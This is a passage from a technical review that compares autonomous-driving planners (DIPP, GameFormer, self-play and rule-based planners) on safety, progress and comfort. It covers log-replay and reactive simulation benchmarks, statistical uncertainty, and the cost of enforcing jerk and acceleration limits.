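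$$u^*=\arg\min_u\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\lVert\omega_i\,c_i(u)\rVert^2$$

It starts from the network's plan, treats each cost as a straight-line function of small changes to that plan, and solves for the change that would reduce the total most. It then applies a fifth of that change and repeats, up to 50 times. The full list of weights $\omega_i$, first hand-set and then fitted to recorded drives, is:

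| Cost $c_i$ | Hand-set weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed minus the speed limit | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Steering angle | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Rate of change of steering | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the lane centre | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Heading relative to the lane | 5 | 3.23 |
| Metres past the stop line at a red light | 10 (fixed) | 10 (fixed) |
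| Metres inside the safe distance | 10 (fixed) | 10 (fixed) |

The costs have different units, so their weights are best compared by example. Being 1 m inside the safe distance at one time step adds (10 × 1)² = 100 to the sum. With the learned weights, driving 5 m/s below the speed limit adds (0.055 × 5)² ≈ 0.076 per step, so the car would have to drive that slowly for more than two minutes to add 100. Braking at 3 m/s² adds only 0.76 per step. The optimiser will therefore brake firmly whenever it predicts a conflict, because the comfort penalty is so small by comparison.

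Learning the weights reduced failures from 13 scenes to 5 and raised progress from 69.1 to 76.3 m. A likely reason is that the safety weight stayed at 10 while the weights on speed and acceleration fell by nearly half. Because the weights are squared in the sum, safety then counted about three times as much relative to speed and acceleration. Better lane-keeping is a less likely explanation, because the weights on lane position and heading fell too.

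To save time, the optimiser checks the safe distance at only ten moments in the plan, and the last three are a second apart. A car crossing at 10 m/s could pass through the planned path between two checks. Replanning every tenth of a second should catch most such cases in time.

### From millimetres to jerk

Huang and colleagues used the 400 interactive scenes and trained GameFormer and DIPP three times each, from different random initializations. A drive succeeds if the car avoids collisions and stays on the route. The RIP baseline trains six copies of the imitation planner DIM and plans with the most pessimistic one.

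| Planner | Success | Progress | Acceleration | Jerk | Lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0% | 6.2 m | 1.59 m/s² | 16.24 m/s³ | 0.66 m/s² |
| RIP | 19.5% | 12.9 m | 1.45 m/s² | 14.97 m/s³ | 0.36 m/s² |
| CQL | 10% | 8.3 m | 3.16 m/s² | 25.31 m/s³ | 0.15 m/s² |
| DIPP, no refinement | 68.1 ± 5.5% | 41.1 m | 1.44 m/s² | 12.58 m/s³ | 0.31 m/s² |
| GameFormer, no refinement | 73.2 ± 6.1% | 44.9 m | 1.19 m/s² | 13.63 m/s³ | 0.32 m/s² |
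| DIPP with refinement | 92.2 ± 0.6% | 51.9 m | 0.58 m/s² | 1.54 m/s³ | 0.11 m/s² |
| GameFormer with refinement | 94.5 ± 0.7% | 52.7 m | 0.53 m/s² | 1.56 m/s³ | 0.10 m/s² |

Refinement improves every metric for both planners. It cuts GameFormer's jerk to about a ninth and its lateral acceleration to about a third. It also makes training more repeatable, since the standard deviation of the success rate falls from about six percentage points to less than one.

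Replanning explains the unrefined network's high jerk, because any error in the first step of a plan goes straight into the drive. Suppose the length of each of those first steps carries an independent random error with a standard deviation $\sigma$. The jerk error is then

$$\sigma_j=\frac{\sqrt{1^2+2^2+1^2}\;\sigma}{\Delta t^3}$$

With $\sigma$ = 7 mm and $\Delta t$ = 0.1 s, this is 17 m/s³, which makes the average absolute jerk about 13.7 m/s³, almost exactly GameFormer's figure without refinement. A 7 mm error is negligible next to an average displacement error of 0.83 m, so training does little to remove it, but the optimiser smooths it out.

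The ratio of jerk to acceleration shows whether a rough ride comes from this kind of jitter or from slower lurches. For pure jitter at ten steps a second, the ratio is about 17 per second. GameFormer's ratio is 11.5 without refinement. With refinement it is 2.9, close to the 3.3 for the recorded drive in the DIPP paper.

The method of output also helps to explain why plain imitation has a jerk of 3.25 m/s³ in DIPP and 16.24 m/s³ in GameFormer. The accelerations are similar, but the ratio of jerk to acceleration is 1.7 in DIPP and 10 in GameFormer. DIPP's imitation network outputs accelerations and steering angles, which a vehicle model converts into smooth movement, whereas GameFormer's outputs positions. This is only part of the explanation, because DIPP's own network has a jerk of 12.58 m/s³ in the GameFormer tests, where projecting its plans onto the route probably added jitter. A jerk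 figure for "imitation learning" therefore applies only to the implementation tested.

Refinement by an optimiser contributes more to GameFormer's success than its modelling of interaction. With the optimiser, a version that predicted each agent independently succeeded in 89.5% of scenes. One level of interaction raised this to 92.25%, two levels to 94% and three to 94.5%, after which it stopped improving. On nuPlan, Distelzweig and colleagues found that adding DIPP's optimiser to GameFormer raised its replay score from 35.0 to 79.8.

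### Early endings

Progress and success rise together partly because a drive that fails stops adding distance. If every completed drive in the GameFormer tests covered 54.7 m and every failed one 18.4 m, GameFormer's progress would be 44.9 m at its unrefined success rate and 52.7 m at its refined one, which are the reported values. The same distances give 43.1 and 51.8 m for DIPP, against reported values of 41.1 and 51.9 m. The gain in progress from refinement could therefore come entirely from fewer drives ending early, without any completed drive becoming faster.

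In some of the DIPP ablations, the planner lost progress beyond what its failed scenes account for. With the crude constant-motion predictor, it failed 19 of 100 scenes and averaged 44.0 m. If the failed drives had covered no distance and the other 81 had gone as far as usual, the average would still have been about 62 m. Unless the failures fell in the scenes with the longest drives, the car must also have driven much more slowly in the scenes it completed, presumably because it kept braking for conflicts that never happened. The car-following rule has a similar shortfall. It averaged 49.4 m, but its failures alone would have left an average of at least 56 m.

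Ending a drive early distorts comfort scores even more. If a recorded route runs straight for five seconds, turns at 2 m/s² for three and runs straight again for seven, a complete drive averages 0.4 m/s² of lateral acceleration. A planner that crashes after four seconds averages zero, a better score, because it never reaches the turn. Neither paper specifies whether the comfort averages include steps after a failure, which would dilute them further.

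In the GameFormer tests, CQL has a lateral acceleration of 0.15 m/s², half that of unrefined GameFormer. It covers 8.3 m per drive and succeeds in 10% of scenes, so it rarely enters a bend at speed. At 2 m/s, a turn with a 10 m radius produces a lateral acceleration of only 0.4 m/s². In the DIPP paper, where CQL drove twice as far, its lateral acceleration was 2.15 m/s². CQL's acceleration and jerk are the worst in the GameFormer table. Its reward function had no penalty for collisions, because the recordings contained none.

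In *GET-DIPP*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2022) replaced DIPP's network with one that also models how lanes connect, and tested it in their own log-replay simulator. Without an optimiser, their network had a jerk of 0.66 m/s³, the lowest of any planner in their comparison and a third of the recorded driver's. But it collided or left the route in 98.5% of scenes.

A comfort average is informative only for planners that finish nearly all their drives. One remedy is to compare planners on the scenes they all complete, although those tend to be the easy ones.

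### Where comfort would cost distance

Limiting acceleration reduces a car's progress much more than limiting jerk does. A car that pulls away from rest at 2 m/s² reaches 10 m/s in five seconds. A car that accelerates at 1 m/s² takes ten seconds and ends up 25 m behind, a gap that remains if both then cruise at the same speed. That gap is a fifth of the distance the first car covers in a 15-second scene. If the first car builds up and releases its 2 m/s² at a jerk of 2 m/s³, it loses only 5 m compared with a car that changes its acceleration instantly. Halving the permitted lateral acceleration lowers the top speed in a bend by 29%.

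DIPP reduces jerk but leaves acceleration at the recorded level, which is why its smoother ride comes with no visible loss of progress. This is not evidence that a planner could also halve its acceleration without losing progress.

Within DIPP's cost function, the price depends on the weights for speed and acceleration. Leaving out traffic and the jerk term, the best five-second plan for a car below the speed limit starts with an acceleration of

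$$a_0=k\tanh(kT)\,(v_{\text{limit}}-v),\qquad k=\frac{\omega_{\text{speed}}}{\omega_{\text{acc}}},\quad T=5\ \text{s}$$

For a car 5 m/s below the limit, the hand-set weights give an acceleration of 0.76 m/s² and the learned ones 0.70 m/s². Doubling the learned speed weight would give 1.8 m/s². Running the same scenes at several such settings, and plotting progress and failures against acceleration, would show how much distance the car loses for a more comfortable ride. Neither paper does this. Comparing the hand-set and learned weights is not a substitute, because seven weights changed at once and the ratio that determines how hard the car pulls away barely changed.

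Work on other data suggests that the trade-off exists but that a planner can avoid part of it. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a car-following rule with one fixed target speed drove aggressively in some scenes and made too little progress in others. The paper's rule-based planner instead tries five target speeds and three sideways offsets at every step, and drives whichever of the 15 combinations scores best. It scores 92.8 on the nuPlan replay test, against 73.4 for Distelzweig and colleagues' version of DIPP.

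*Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that, on a hard subset of nuPlan scenes, changing the reward weights had only a minor effect on the score. Removing the progress term lowered the score most. However, a combined score can hide a trade-off if a gain in comfort offsets a loss in distance travelled.

A planner can also reduce collisions by making less progress. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), removing the progress term from a refinement step cut collisions on 36 simulated routes from 10 to 2, but the car covered much less ground. The paper doesn't report jerk for that version. *Urban Driver* (2021) comes closer to showing how changing the objective affects comfort, since increasing a single training weight makes the driving smoother. It also scores jerk and lateral acceleration separately and finds that most of the discomfort is longitudinal.

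### How far chance can move the scores

With 100 scenes, DIPP's 5% collision rate is five scenes. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ scenes is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96\ \text{for }95\%$$

This gives 2% to 11% for DIPP and 3% to 14% for the version with separate training, which collided in 7 scenes. The test therefore cannot show that joint training makes driving safer, although Huang and colleagues draw that conclusion. Both planners drove the same scenes, but comparing them scene by scene would not help enough. At best, DIPP avoids two of the other planner's collisions and adds none of its own. If the planners were equally safe, two such differences would both favor the same planner half the time. Reliably distinguishing a true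 collision rate of 5% from one of 7% takes about 2,200 scenes per planner if each drives its own set.

Sampling error cannot explain the larger differences. The interval for the car-following rule's 28% runs from 20% to 38%, well away from DIPP's, and some planners finish no scenes while others finish 95. The drop from 13 failures to 5 with learned weights is borderline.

The "±" figures in the GameFormer results measure how much the score changes when the same network is trained again. Refinement adds 21 points, far more than the variation between training runs. Without refinement, GameFormer leads DIPP by five points, which is less than one standard deviation. With refinement, it leads by 2.3 points, more than three standard deviations, so that lead is probably real on these 400 scenes. But all the runs use the same scenes, so the "±" figures don't include variation between scenes. On another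 400 scenes of the same kind, GameFormer's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 96%.

Three runs are also very few. *MOVER* (2026), a study of a different planner, points out that a two-sided sign test on three paired runs cannot give a p-value below 0.25, even if one method wins all three. A later planner, *Hybrid-Prediction Integrated Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), has a success rate on Waymo scenes 1.5% higher than its developers' earlier method. In a set of 400 scenes, a gain of 1.5 points is six drives.

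Results from other laboratories vary more than any of these intervals suggest. When Zhang and colleagues reran both planners on the Waymo scenes, DIPP succeeded in 85.4% and GameFormer in 82.3%, reversing the original order and putting GameFormer 12 points below its original score. In their runs, GameFormer drove further than DIPP (51.3 against 45.0 m) but failed more often and had higher lateral acceleration. This may reflect a trade-off that the original results don't show, but an error in the setup is at least as likely, because GameFormer's lateral acceleration averaged 2.44 m/s², about 23 times the recorded driver's in the DIPP paper and 24 times GameFormer's original figure.

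Sun and colleagues compared their results with DIPP's published scores rather than rerunning DIPP. DIPP was tested on 100 scenes, but Sun and colleagues' percentages correspond to whole numbers of scenes only if they simulated 133. Their best planner collided in 5 scenes (3.8%), which they present as an improvement on DIPP's 5%. It also left the route in 3 scenes, so its total failure rate was 6.0%, compared with 5% for DIPP.

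### Replayed cars and the recorded route

A gentle start can cause the same kind of rear collision as the late left turn. If the ego vehicle pulls away at 1 m/s² where the recorded driver used 2 m/s², it ends up 25 m behind the recording, and a replayed car that was 15 m behind the recorded driver drives through it. On a real road, the gentler start would have delayed the follower by a few seconds.

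Log replay can therefore lower a planner's success rate because it made less progress. This undermines log replay as a test of whether comfort reduces progress or success, since a planner that gives up distance for a gentler ride may appear unsafe. It may also exaggerate the car-following rule's 28% collision rate. After ten seconds, that planner is on average 30 m from the recorded position, compared with 9 m for DIPP, so the vehicles behind it are much more likely to hit it. Huang and colleagues do not separate rear-end collisions from those the ego vehicle causes.

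*NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that earlier research traced the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to agents that do not react. A simple correction is to assign fault. Li and colleagues count a collision against the ego vehicle unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. However, this rule would not penalize a planner that is hit from behind after braking hard for no reason, even though such braking is dangerous in real traffic.

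The GameFormer tests are also easier because the reference route comes from the recorded future and the refined planner stays close to it. In a scene that Huang and colleagues chose for its lane change, the planner receives the decision to change lanes and much of the path, so it mainly has to control its speed. This nearly guarantees a low off-route rate, and much of the lateral acceleration depends on the shape of a path that a competent driver has already taken.

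## Planners driving among simulated traffic that reacts

In log replay, a replayed car can drive through an ego vehicle that pulls away more gently than the recorded driver did. Reactive traffic removes that penalty on gentle driving, so it should give a fairer test of whether comfort reduces distance travelled or success. Many of these tests on the Waymo data run in Waymax, whose measures leave out jerk. The clearest evidence on comfort comes from PufferDrive, a much faster simulator that loads the same recorded scenes, where researchers have varied the comfort limits while keeping the training the same.

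### What Waymax measures

Waymax sets up each scene from the first second of a recording and then simulates eight more seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. Fu and colleagues score the simulated drive with six measures:

| Measure | How Waymax computes it |
|---|---|
| Collision | The ego vehicle's box overlaps another object's box, seen from above, at any step |
| Off-road | The ego vehicle is on the wrong side of a road edge at any step |
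| Off-route | The ego vehicle is too far from every path on its route, or clearly closer to a path off it |
| Kinematic infeasibility | The movement between two steps needs more than 6 m/s² of acceleration or a path curvature above 0.3 per metre |
| Distance from the log | Distance from the recorded position at the same moment, averaged over all steps (an ADE) |
| Route progress | Distance along the route as a share of the recorded distance |

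If the recorded drive starts at distance $d_p$ along the route and ends at $d_q$, and the ego vehicle has reached $d_x$, its progress is

$$\frac{d_x-d_p}{d_q-d_p}$$

A car that drives past the recorded end point scores more than 100% on progress. Averaging this ratio over scenes gives great weight to scenes in which the recorded car barely moved. Suppose the recorded cars cover 50, 50 and 2 m in three scenes, and a planner covers 52, 52 and 12 m. The planner's average progress is 269%, although it drove only 14% further in total than the recorded cars.

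Kinematic infeasibility is the closest thing Waymax has to a comfort measure, and a table caption in the Waymax paper calls it "the comfort metric". Fu and colleagues set the limits at roughly the largest values in the recorded ego drives. The check treats acceleration and curvature separately, so it passes a curvature of 0.3 per metre at 10 m/s. That means a lateral acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times gravity, and an ordinary car's tyres would slide long before reaching it. The check also doesn't limit how fast acceleration changes, so a car can switch from 6 m/s² of acceleration to 6 m/s² of braking in one step, a jerk of 120 m/s³, and pass.

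None of the six measures covers red lights or stop signs, and the collision measure does not assign fault. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a planner trained on 50,000 maps without human data collided in 7.6% of drives among car-following traffic, but was at fault in only 3.8% of drives.

### How the simulated drivers react

Waymax's standard reactive test moves its agents with the intelligent driver model, whose formula for acceleration is

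$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $v$ is the agent's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap $s^*$ grows with both speeds. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, use a target speed of 15 m/s, a minimum gap $s_0$ of 1 m, a time gap $T$ of 1.5 s, an acceleration $a$ of 1 m/s² and a braking value $b$ of 3 m/s².

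With those settings, consider an agent driving at 10 m/s when a planner pulls out 15 m in front of it at 5 m/s. The agent's desired gap is about 30 m, so it immediately brakes at 3.3 m/s². If the planner pulls out only 8 m ahead, the formula gives a deceleration of nearly 14 m/s², more than a car's brakes can deliver on a dry road. Unless the simulator caps the braking, the agent avoids a crash that a real driver could not.

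The rule also has no reaction time, and its agents never change lanes. In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) regard simulators with such simple drivers as useful for testing at scale but weak on realism. Distelzweig and colleagues used the realism score from Waymo's Sim Agents contest and measured 0.67 for the rule, 0.74 for SMART, a network that imitates recorded traffic, and 0.80 for the recordings.

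A planner can learn to depend on drivers who always brake. Fu and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning among car-following agents, and it collided in 6.5% of scenes among those agents but in 25.2% among replayed cars. When trained among replayed cars instead, the same network collided in 4.9% of scenes among car-following agents and 8.7% among replayed cars. Testing only among car-following agents would have missed most of the difference between the two planners, which was 1.6 points there and 16.5 points in replay.

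Distelzweig and colleagues built a test suite, BehaviorBench, to measure this dependence across more kinds of traffic. They picked the 1,000 scenes with the most interaction from the dataset's validation set, using a score that is higher for scenes with crossing paths, near-collisions, or a necessary lane change or turn. A planner has to reach a goal point without causing a collision or leaving the road. One planner learned by self-play, in which a single network drives every car in the scene and improves by trial and error. Another is PDM, the rule-based planner that picks the best of 15 candidate manoeuvres at each step.

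| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner: at-fault collisions | Goals reached | PDM: at-fault collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play network | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Car-following rule | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 31.2% |
| Cautious learned drivers | 5.1% | 69.6% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 63.7% | 3.1% | 21.2% |

The self-play planner is eight times as likely to cause a collision among car-following agents as among copies of itself, and more than forty times as likely in replay. PDM rarely hits anyone but often gets stuck, especially behind cautious drivers. One such driver stayed at the entrance to a junction for an entire scene.

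Distelzweig and colleagues trained the self-play network for 100 billion steps, but its collision rate among car-following agents did not steadily improve. *CounterPlay* (2026) starts from a self-play network that still failed to yield and ran out of time. It trains the network further from moments shortly before its failures, which raised its BehaviorBench score by about 8 points more than ordinary continued training did.

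### Safer planners with more and less progress

Two planners from 2026 report results on Waymax with car-following agents:

| Planner | Collisions | Off-road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | 0.61% | 0.32% | 100% |
| Imitation (Fu and colleagues) | 4.59% | 1.11% | 129.8% |
| PlanT | 3.08% | 2.29% | 95.4% |
| LatentDriver | 3.17% | 2.33% | 99.6% |
| ConsistencyPlanner | 2.77% | 2.09% | 93.7% |
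| CarPLAN without its two additions | 2.61% | 1.77% | 95.3% |
| CarPLAN | 2.43% | 1.51% | 97.0% |

*ConsistencyPlanner* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn random noise into a driving action in a single step, whereas a diffusion model needs many. The single step took 15 milliseconds, compared with 122 for the diffusion version, and the two had almost the same off-road rate and progress. Among the planners in the paper's comparison that receive the same route information, ConsistencyPlanner has the lowest collision rate but also the lowest progress.

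Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost progress to cautious driving, particularly at junctions. Their tests of the design are consistent with this explanation. When they replaced a simple decoder with a more elaborate one, off-road driving fell from 2.39% to 2.09% and collisions from 2.82% to 2.77%, but progress also fell, from 95.0% to 93.7%.

These tests can show a trade-off between safety and progress because the simulation always runs for the full eight seconds. In the log-replay studies, a crash ended the drive, so a safer planner automatically covered more ground. Progress is capped at 100% in each scene, so only falling short of the recorded distance affects it. An average of 93.7% could mean that the car is slightly slow everywhere, or that it fails to move at all in one scene out of sixteen, which a passenger would notice much more.

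*CarPLAN* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improves both safety and progress with two additions to an existing imitation planner. During training, the network also predicts how the distance between the ego vehicle and each nearby agent or map feature will change. The decoder selects two of 16 specialised subnetworks for each scene. Distance prediction alone cut collisions from 2.61% to 2.47% and off-road driving from 1.77% to 1.52%, and raised progress by about half a point.

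CarPLAN also reports an arrival rate, the share of drives that the ego vehicle completes without a safety violation, which rose from 87.5% to 89.9%. Collisions and off-road driving can explain at most 3.9 points of the remaining 10.1%, so at least 6.2% of drives had no safety violation but still did not arrive. Hesitation seems to cause more of this planner's incomplete drives than crashes do.

Neither paper measures comfort on Waymax, although Zhang and colleagues describe their trajectories as safe and comfortable.

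### Fewer collisions than the recorded driver

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a planner over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without any human data. Their simulator is called Gigaflow, and later papers use that name for the planner too. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach with networks a tenth of the size, on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. Their comparison on the Waymax validation scenes, with car-following agents, includes the recorded drive:

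| Driver | Collisions | Distance from the log | Route progress | Total distance driven | Kinematic infeasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | 0.61% | 0 m | 100% | 100% | 4.33% |
| Gigaflow | 0.43% | 5.87 m | 146% | 107% | 0.14% |
| Tartu planner, Transformer | 2.20% | 8.34 m | 162% | 120% | 0.10% |
| Tartu planner, Deep Sets | 4.32% | 11.38 m | 207% | 137% | 0.10% |

Gigaflow is nearly 6 m from the recorded position on average, yet it collides less often than the recorded car. An open-loop test would have counted that distance as a serious error. Its route progress and total distance differ because of the averaging effect described above. It drove only about 7% further than the recorded cars overall, but the ratio was presumably much larger in scenes where those cars were creeping or waiting.

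The recorded car collides in 0.61% of scenes, or about one in 160, but these are not real crashes. If a scene covers about 60 m, that rate would mean a crash every 10 km. Fu and colleagues attribute the collisions to noise in the boxes and the logged data. Gigaflow's result shows that a planner can score below 0.61%, which they treat as a lower bound. A planner that leaves a little more room than the recorded driver did can avoid an overlap that exists only because a box was a few centimetres too wide.

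Flaws in the scenes still cause some of the remaining collisions. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures of their own planners. In 20% of them, another vehicle had appeared in front of the ego vehicle or inside it. In a further 32%, the ego vehicle drove too close to a road edge or swung its rear into one. Without the road-edge failures, the starting positions account for roughly a third of the collisions. For the Transformer planner, that is about 0.7% of all scenes, close to the figure for the recorded drive. This is a rough estimate from only 56 cases, but it suggests that when collision rates are low, differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mostly reflect how planners handle bad data.

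A collision rate can also miss much of the same planners' bad driving. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters at junctions in which one car came from a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the stop lines from the network changed the outcome in one encounter. The planners had learned to avoid each other but not who should go first, which would be dangerous among drivers who expect them to follow the rules.

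### Comfort as a price in the reward

Self-play trains networks to maximize a reward, and the usual way to make them drive comfortably is to subtract a small penalty for each uncomfortable step. The reward in the Tartu study subtracts at most 0.01 for a step with more than 3 m/s² of longitudinal or lateral acceleration, adds 0.25 for reaching a waypoint, and subtracts up to 2 for a collision at 10 m/s. It has no penalty for jerk. At the maximum penalties, the planner breaks even if it brakes hard for 2.5 seconds to gain a waypoint, or drives uncomfortably for 20 seconds to avoid the collision.

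BehaviorBench gives each drive a comfort score. At every step it counts up to three violations: longitudinal acceleration above 3 m/s², lateral acceleration above 3 m/s², and jerk above 5 m/s³ in either direction. A drive without violations scores 100, and one that breaks all three limits at every step scores 0. Among car-following agents on the 1,000 interactive scenes, the planners line up like this:

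| Planner | Goals reached | At-fault collisions | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following rule | 15.4% | 1.7% | 94.3 |
| PDM | 24.8% | 1.7% | 90.6 |
| SMART | 34.0% | 14.3% | 48.2 |
| PDM with self-play as a fallback | 76.7% | 0.8% | 45.7 |
| Self-play | 80.2% | 4.0% | 27.9 |

Planners that reach more goals drive less comfortably. The self-play planner's comfort score of 27.9 means it breaks, on average, more than two of the three limits at every step.

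The car-following rule and PDM fail mainly because they cannot change lanes, and the self-play planner is rough because its reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road. These results therefore don't show that a more comfortable planner must fail more often. Comfort makes up only a fifth of the quality score, which counts only for successful drives, so the benchmark's total penalizes a planner only slightly for reaching its goals roughly.

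Distelzweig and colleagues also isolated the effect of the comfort penalty. They trained one network to drive with reward weights given as an input, so they could change a single weight without changing the network. Setting the comfort weight to zero raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive and average speed from 8.95 to 9.79 m/s. At-fault collisions rose from 3.7% to 3.9% and off-road driving from 1.3% to 1.6%. The comfort penalty therefore removed nearly 90% of the violations and reduced average speed by about 9%, with no loss of safety.

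Slower or more cautious driving was sometimes less smooth. Halving the speed limit in the same network added 4.2 violations per drive, probably because the car kept braking to stay under the limit. A cautious setting with a very long safety gap was also rougher than the normal setting, since the car constantly adjusted its speed to keep the gap.

### Comfort limits built into the controls

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that its agents reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes, with collisions and off-road driving together below 0.8%. Rothenhäusler and colleagues obtained a similar safety figure, 0.73%, with PufferDrive's standard controls, and found that the cars often avoided collisions at the last second by braking sharply and steering hard at the same time.

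The standard controls allow abrupt changes in acceleration and steering. At each step the network picks one of seven accelerations and one of 13 steering commands (91 combinations), and the simulator carries out the choice exactly, without limiting how much it differs from the previous one. With PufferDrive's default acceleration range of −4 to 4 m/s², a car can go from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second, at a jerk of 80 m/s³.

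A simple fix would be to work out which commands are comfortable and clip the rest to the nearest permitted value. This fails at speed. For a car on a straight road at steady speed, with wheelbase $L$, a lateral jerk limit $j_{\max}$ permits a steering rate of at most about

$$\dot\delta_{\max}\approx\frac{j_{\max}\,L}{v^2}$$

For illustration, a jerk limit of 2 m/s³ and a wheelbase of 2.8 m permit a steering rate of 12.8° per second at 5 m/s, 3.2° per second at 10 m/s and 0.8° per second at 20 m/s. If the 13 steering commands are spaced 5° per second apart, from −30° to 30° per second, then at 10 m/s clipping reduces the twelve nonzero commands to 3.2° per second left or right. The network still chooses among 13 commands, but the car can only hold the wheel still or turn it at the maximum permitted rate. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this "grid collapse".

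Their solution is to move the 91 combinations at every step so that they fill the comfortable range. The main difficulty is that steering and acceleration are linked, because the lateral acceleration depends on both:

$$\omega_{t+1}=\frac{v_t\tan(\delta_t+\dot\delta_t\,\Delta t)}{L},\qquad a^{\text{lat}}_{t+1}=v_{t+1}\,\omega_{t+1}$$

The turning rate $\omega_{t+1}$ depends only on the current speed and the steering command. Once the steering command is fixed, lateral acceleration is simply proportional to the next speed, and the simulator can solve for the permitted speeds directly. It does so in five stages:

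1. From the last accelerations and the limits on acceleration and jerk, it works out the permitted range of the next longitudinal and lateral acceleration.
2. It takes 17 possible steering rates around the previous one and computes the turning rate for each.
3. For each steering rate, it divides the permitted lateral accelerations by the turning rate. This gives the permitted speeds and therefore the permitted accelerations, which it combines with the longitudinal range.
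4. It finds the largest rectangle of accelerations and steering rates in which every combination is permitted, and includes the previous action whenever possible.
5. It spreads the 7 accelerations and 13 steering rates over that rectangle, with the previous action in the middle and the limits at the ends.

In the example at 10 m/s, the 13 steering commands are now about 0.5° per second apart. If the car is braking at 0.5 m/s² and the longitudinal jerk limit is also 2 m/s³, the seven accelerations run from −0.7 to −0.3 m/s². The middle option always keeps the car's current steering and acceleration when that is still comfortable.

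The method has two drawbacks. The rectangle leaves out some permitted combinations, so the car cannot make some comfortable moves. The same network output also produces different movements in different situations, so the network needs the previous action and the edges of the rectangle as additional inputs.

### What the limits cost

Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained each version three times, for two billion steps each time, on 80,000 scenes from the dataset and tested it on 10,000 others. The reward covered goals, collisions and leaving the road. They used two of Bae and colleagues' driver profiles, an aggressive one based on the extremes of human driving and a normal one based on what seated passengers tolerate.

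| Controls | Limits | Goals reached | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Jerk commands | none | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Jerk commands, smaller grid | aggressive | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Clipped | aggressive | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Re-spaced | aggressive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Jerk commands, smaller grid | normal | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% |
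| Clipped | normal | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Re-spaced | normal | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

With the standard controls, the cars were outside even the aggressive envelope on far more than a quarter of their steps, mostly because of lateral jerk. The worst jerk was about 46 times its limit, while the worst acceleration was nearly twice its limit, so the problem is mainly how suddenly the cars brake and swerve. Commanding jerk directly does not solve this by itself, because some commands in PufferDrive's jerk grid already exceed the limit. With re-spaced controls, the cars violated the limits on fewer than 0.01% of steps, and the worst jerk was 0.26% over its limit.

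Clipping removes the violations almost as well as re-spacing does, and the re-spaced planner reaches only slightly more goals, by 0.12 points under the aggressive profile and 0.22 under the normal one. Under the normal profile, it also collides slightly more often. In a slalom that Rothenhäusler and colleagues built by hand, the re-spaced planner reached its goals, while the planner with the smaller jerk grid strayed from the route and missed some of its goals. Grid collapse may matter in tight manoeuvres like these but rarely in ordinary traffic.

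Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that enforcing the limits costs little, since the aggressive profile lowers the goals reached by under two points. Collisions, however, more than triple, from 0.48% to 1.65%. It helps to separate the reasons for missing a goal. PufferDrive removes a car when it collides, leaves the road or reaches its goal, so any car left over has run out of time. By that reckoning, the re-spaced planner's losses divide as follows:

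| Change in limits | Goals lost | Extra collisions | Extra off-road | Extra time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From none to aggressive | 1.85 points | 1.17 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| From aggressive to normal | 4.16 points | 0.62 | 0.44 | 3.10 |

The first step adds almost no delay, and nearly all of the goals lost are crashes or departures from the road. The second step mostly adds delay. Scenes last only 9.1 seconds, so a car that accelerates gently may just arrive late, which in real life would be a delay of a second or two. More than half of the normal profile's 6-point drop in goals reached is therefore probably harmless.

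The extra crashes are more serious, and they show that the simulator had been letting the planner avoid collisions with sudden movements. Suppose a car at 10 m/s has to move 2 m sideways to miss an obstacle. If it can jump straight to a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s², it needs 0.8 seconds and can start 8 m away. With a jerk limit of 2 m/s³, it needs about 1.8 seconds and must start 18 m away. The reward doesn't encourage the unlimited planner to look that far ahead, because a late swerve works just as well and isn't penalized. In these scenes, sudden movements would avoid more than two thirds of the limited planner's collisions.

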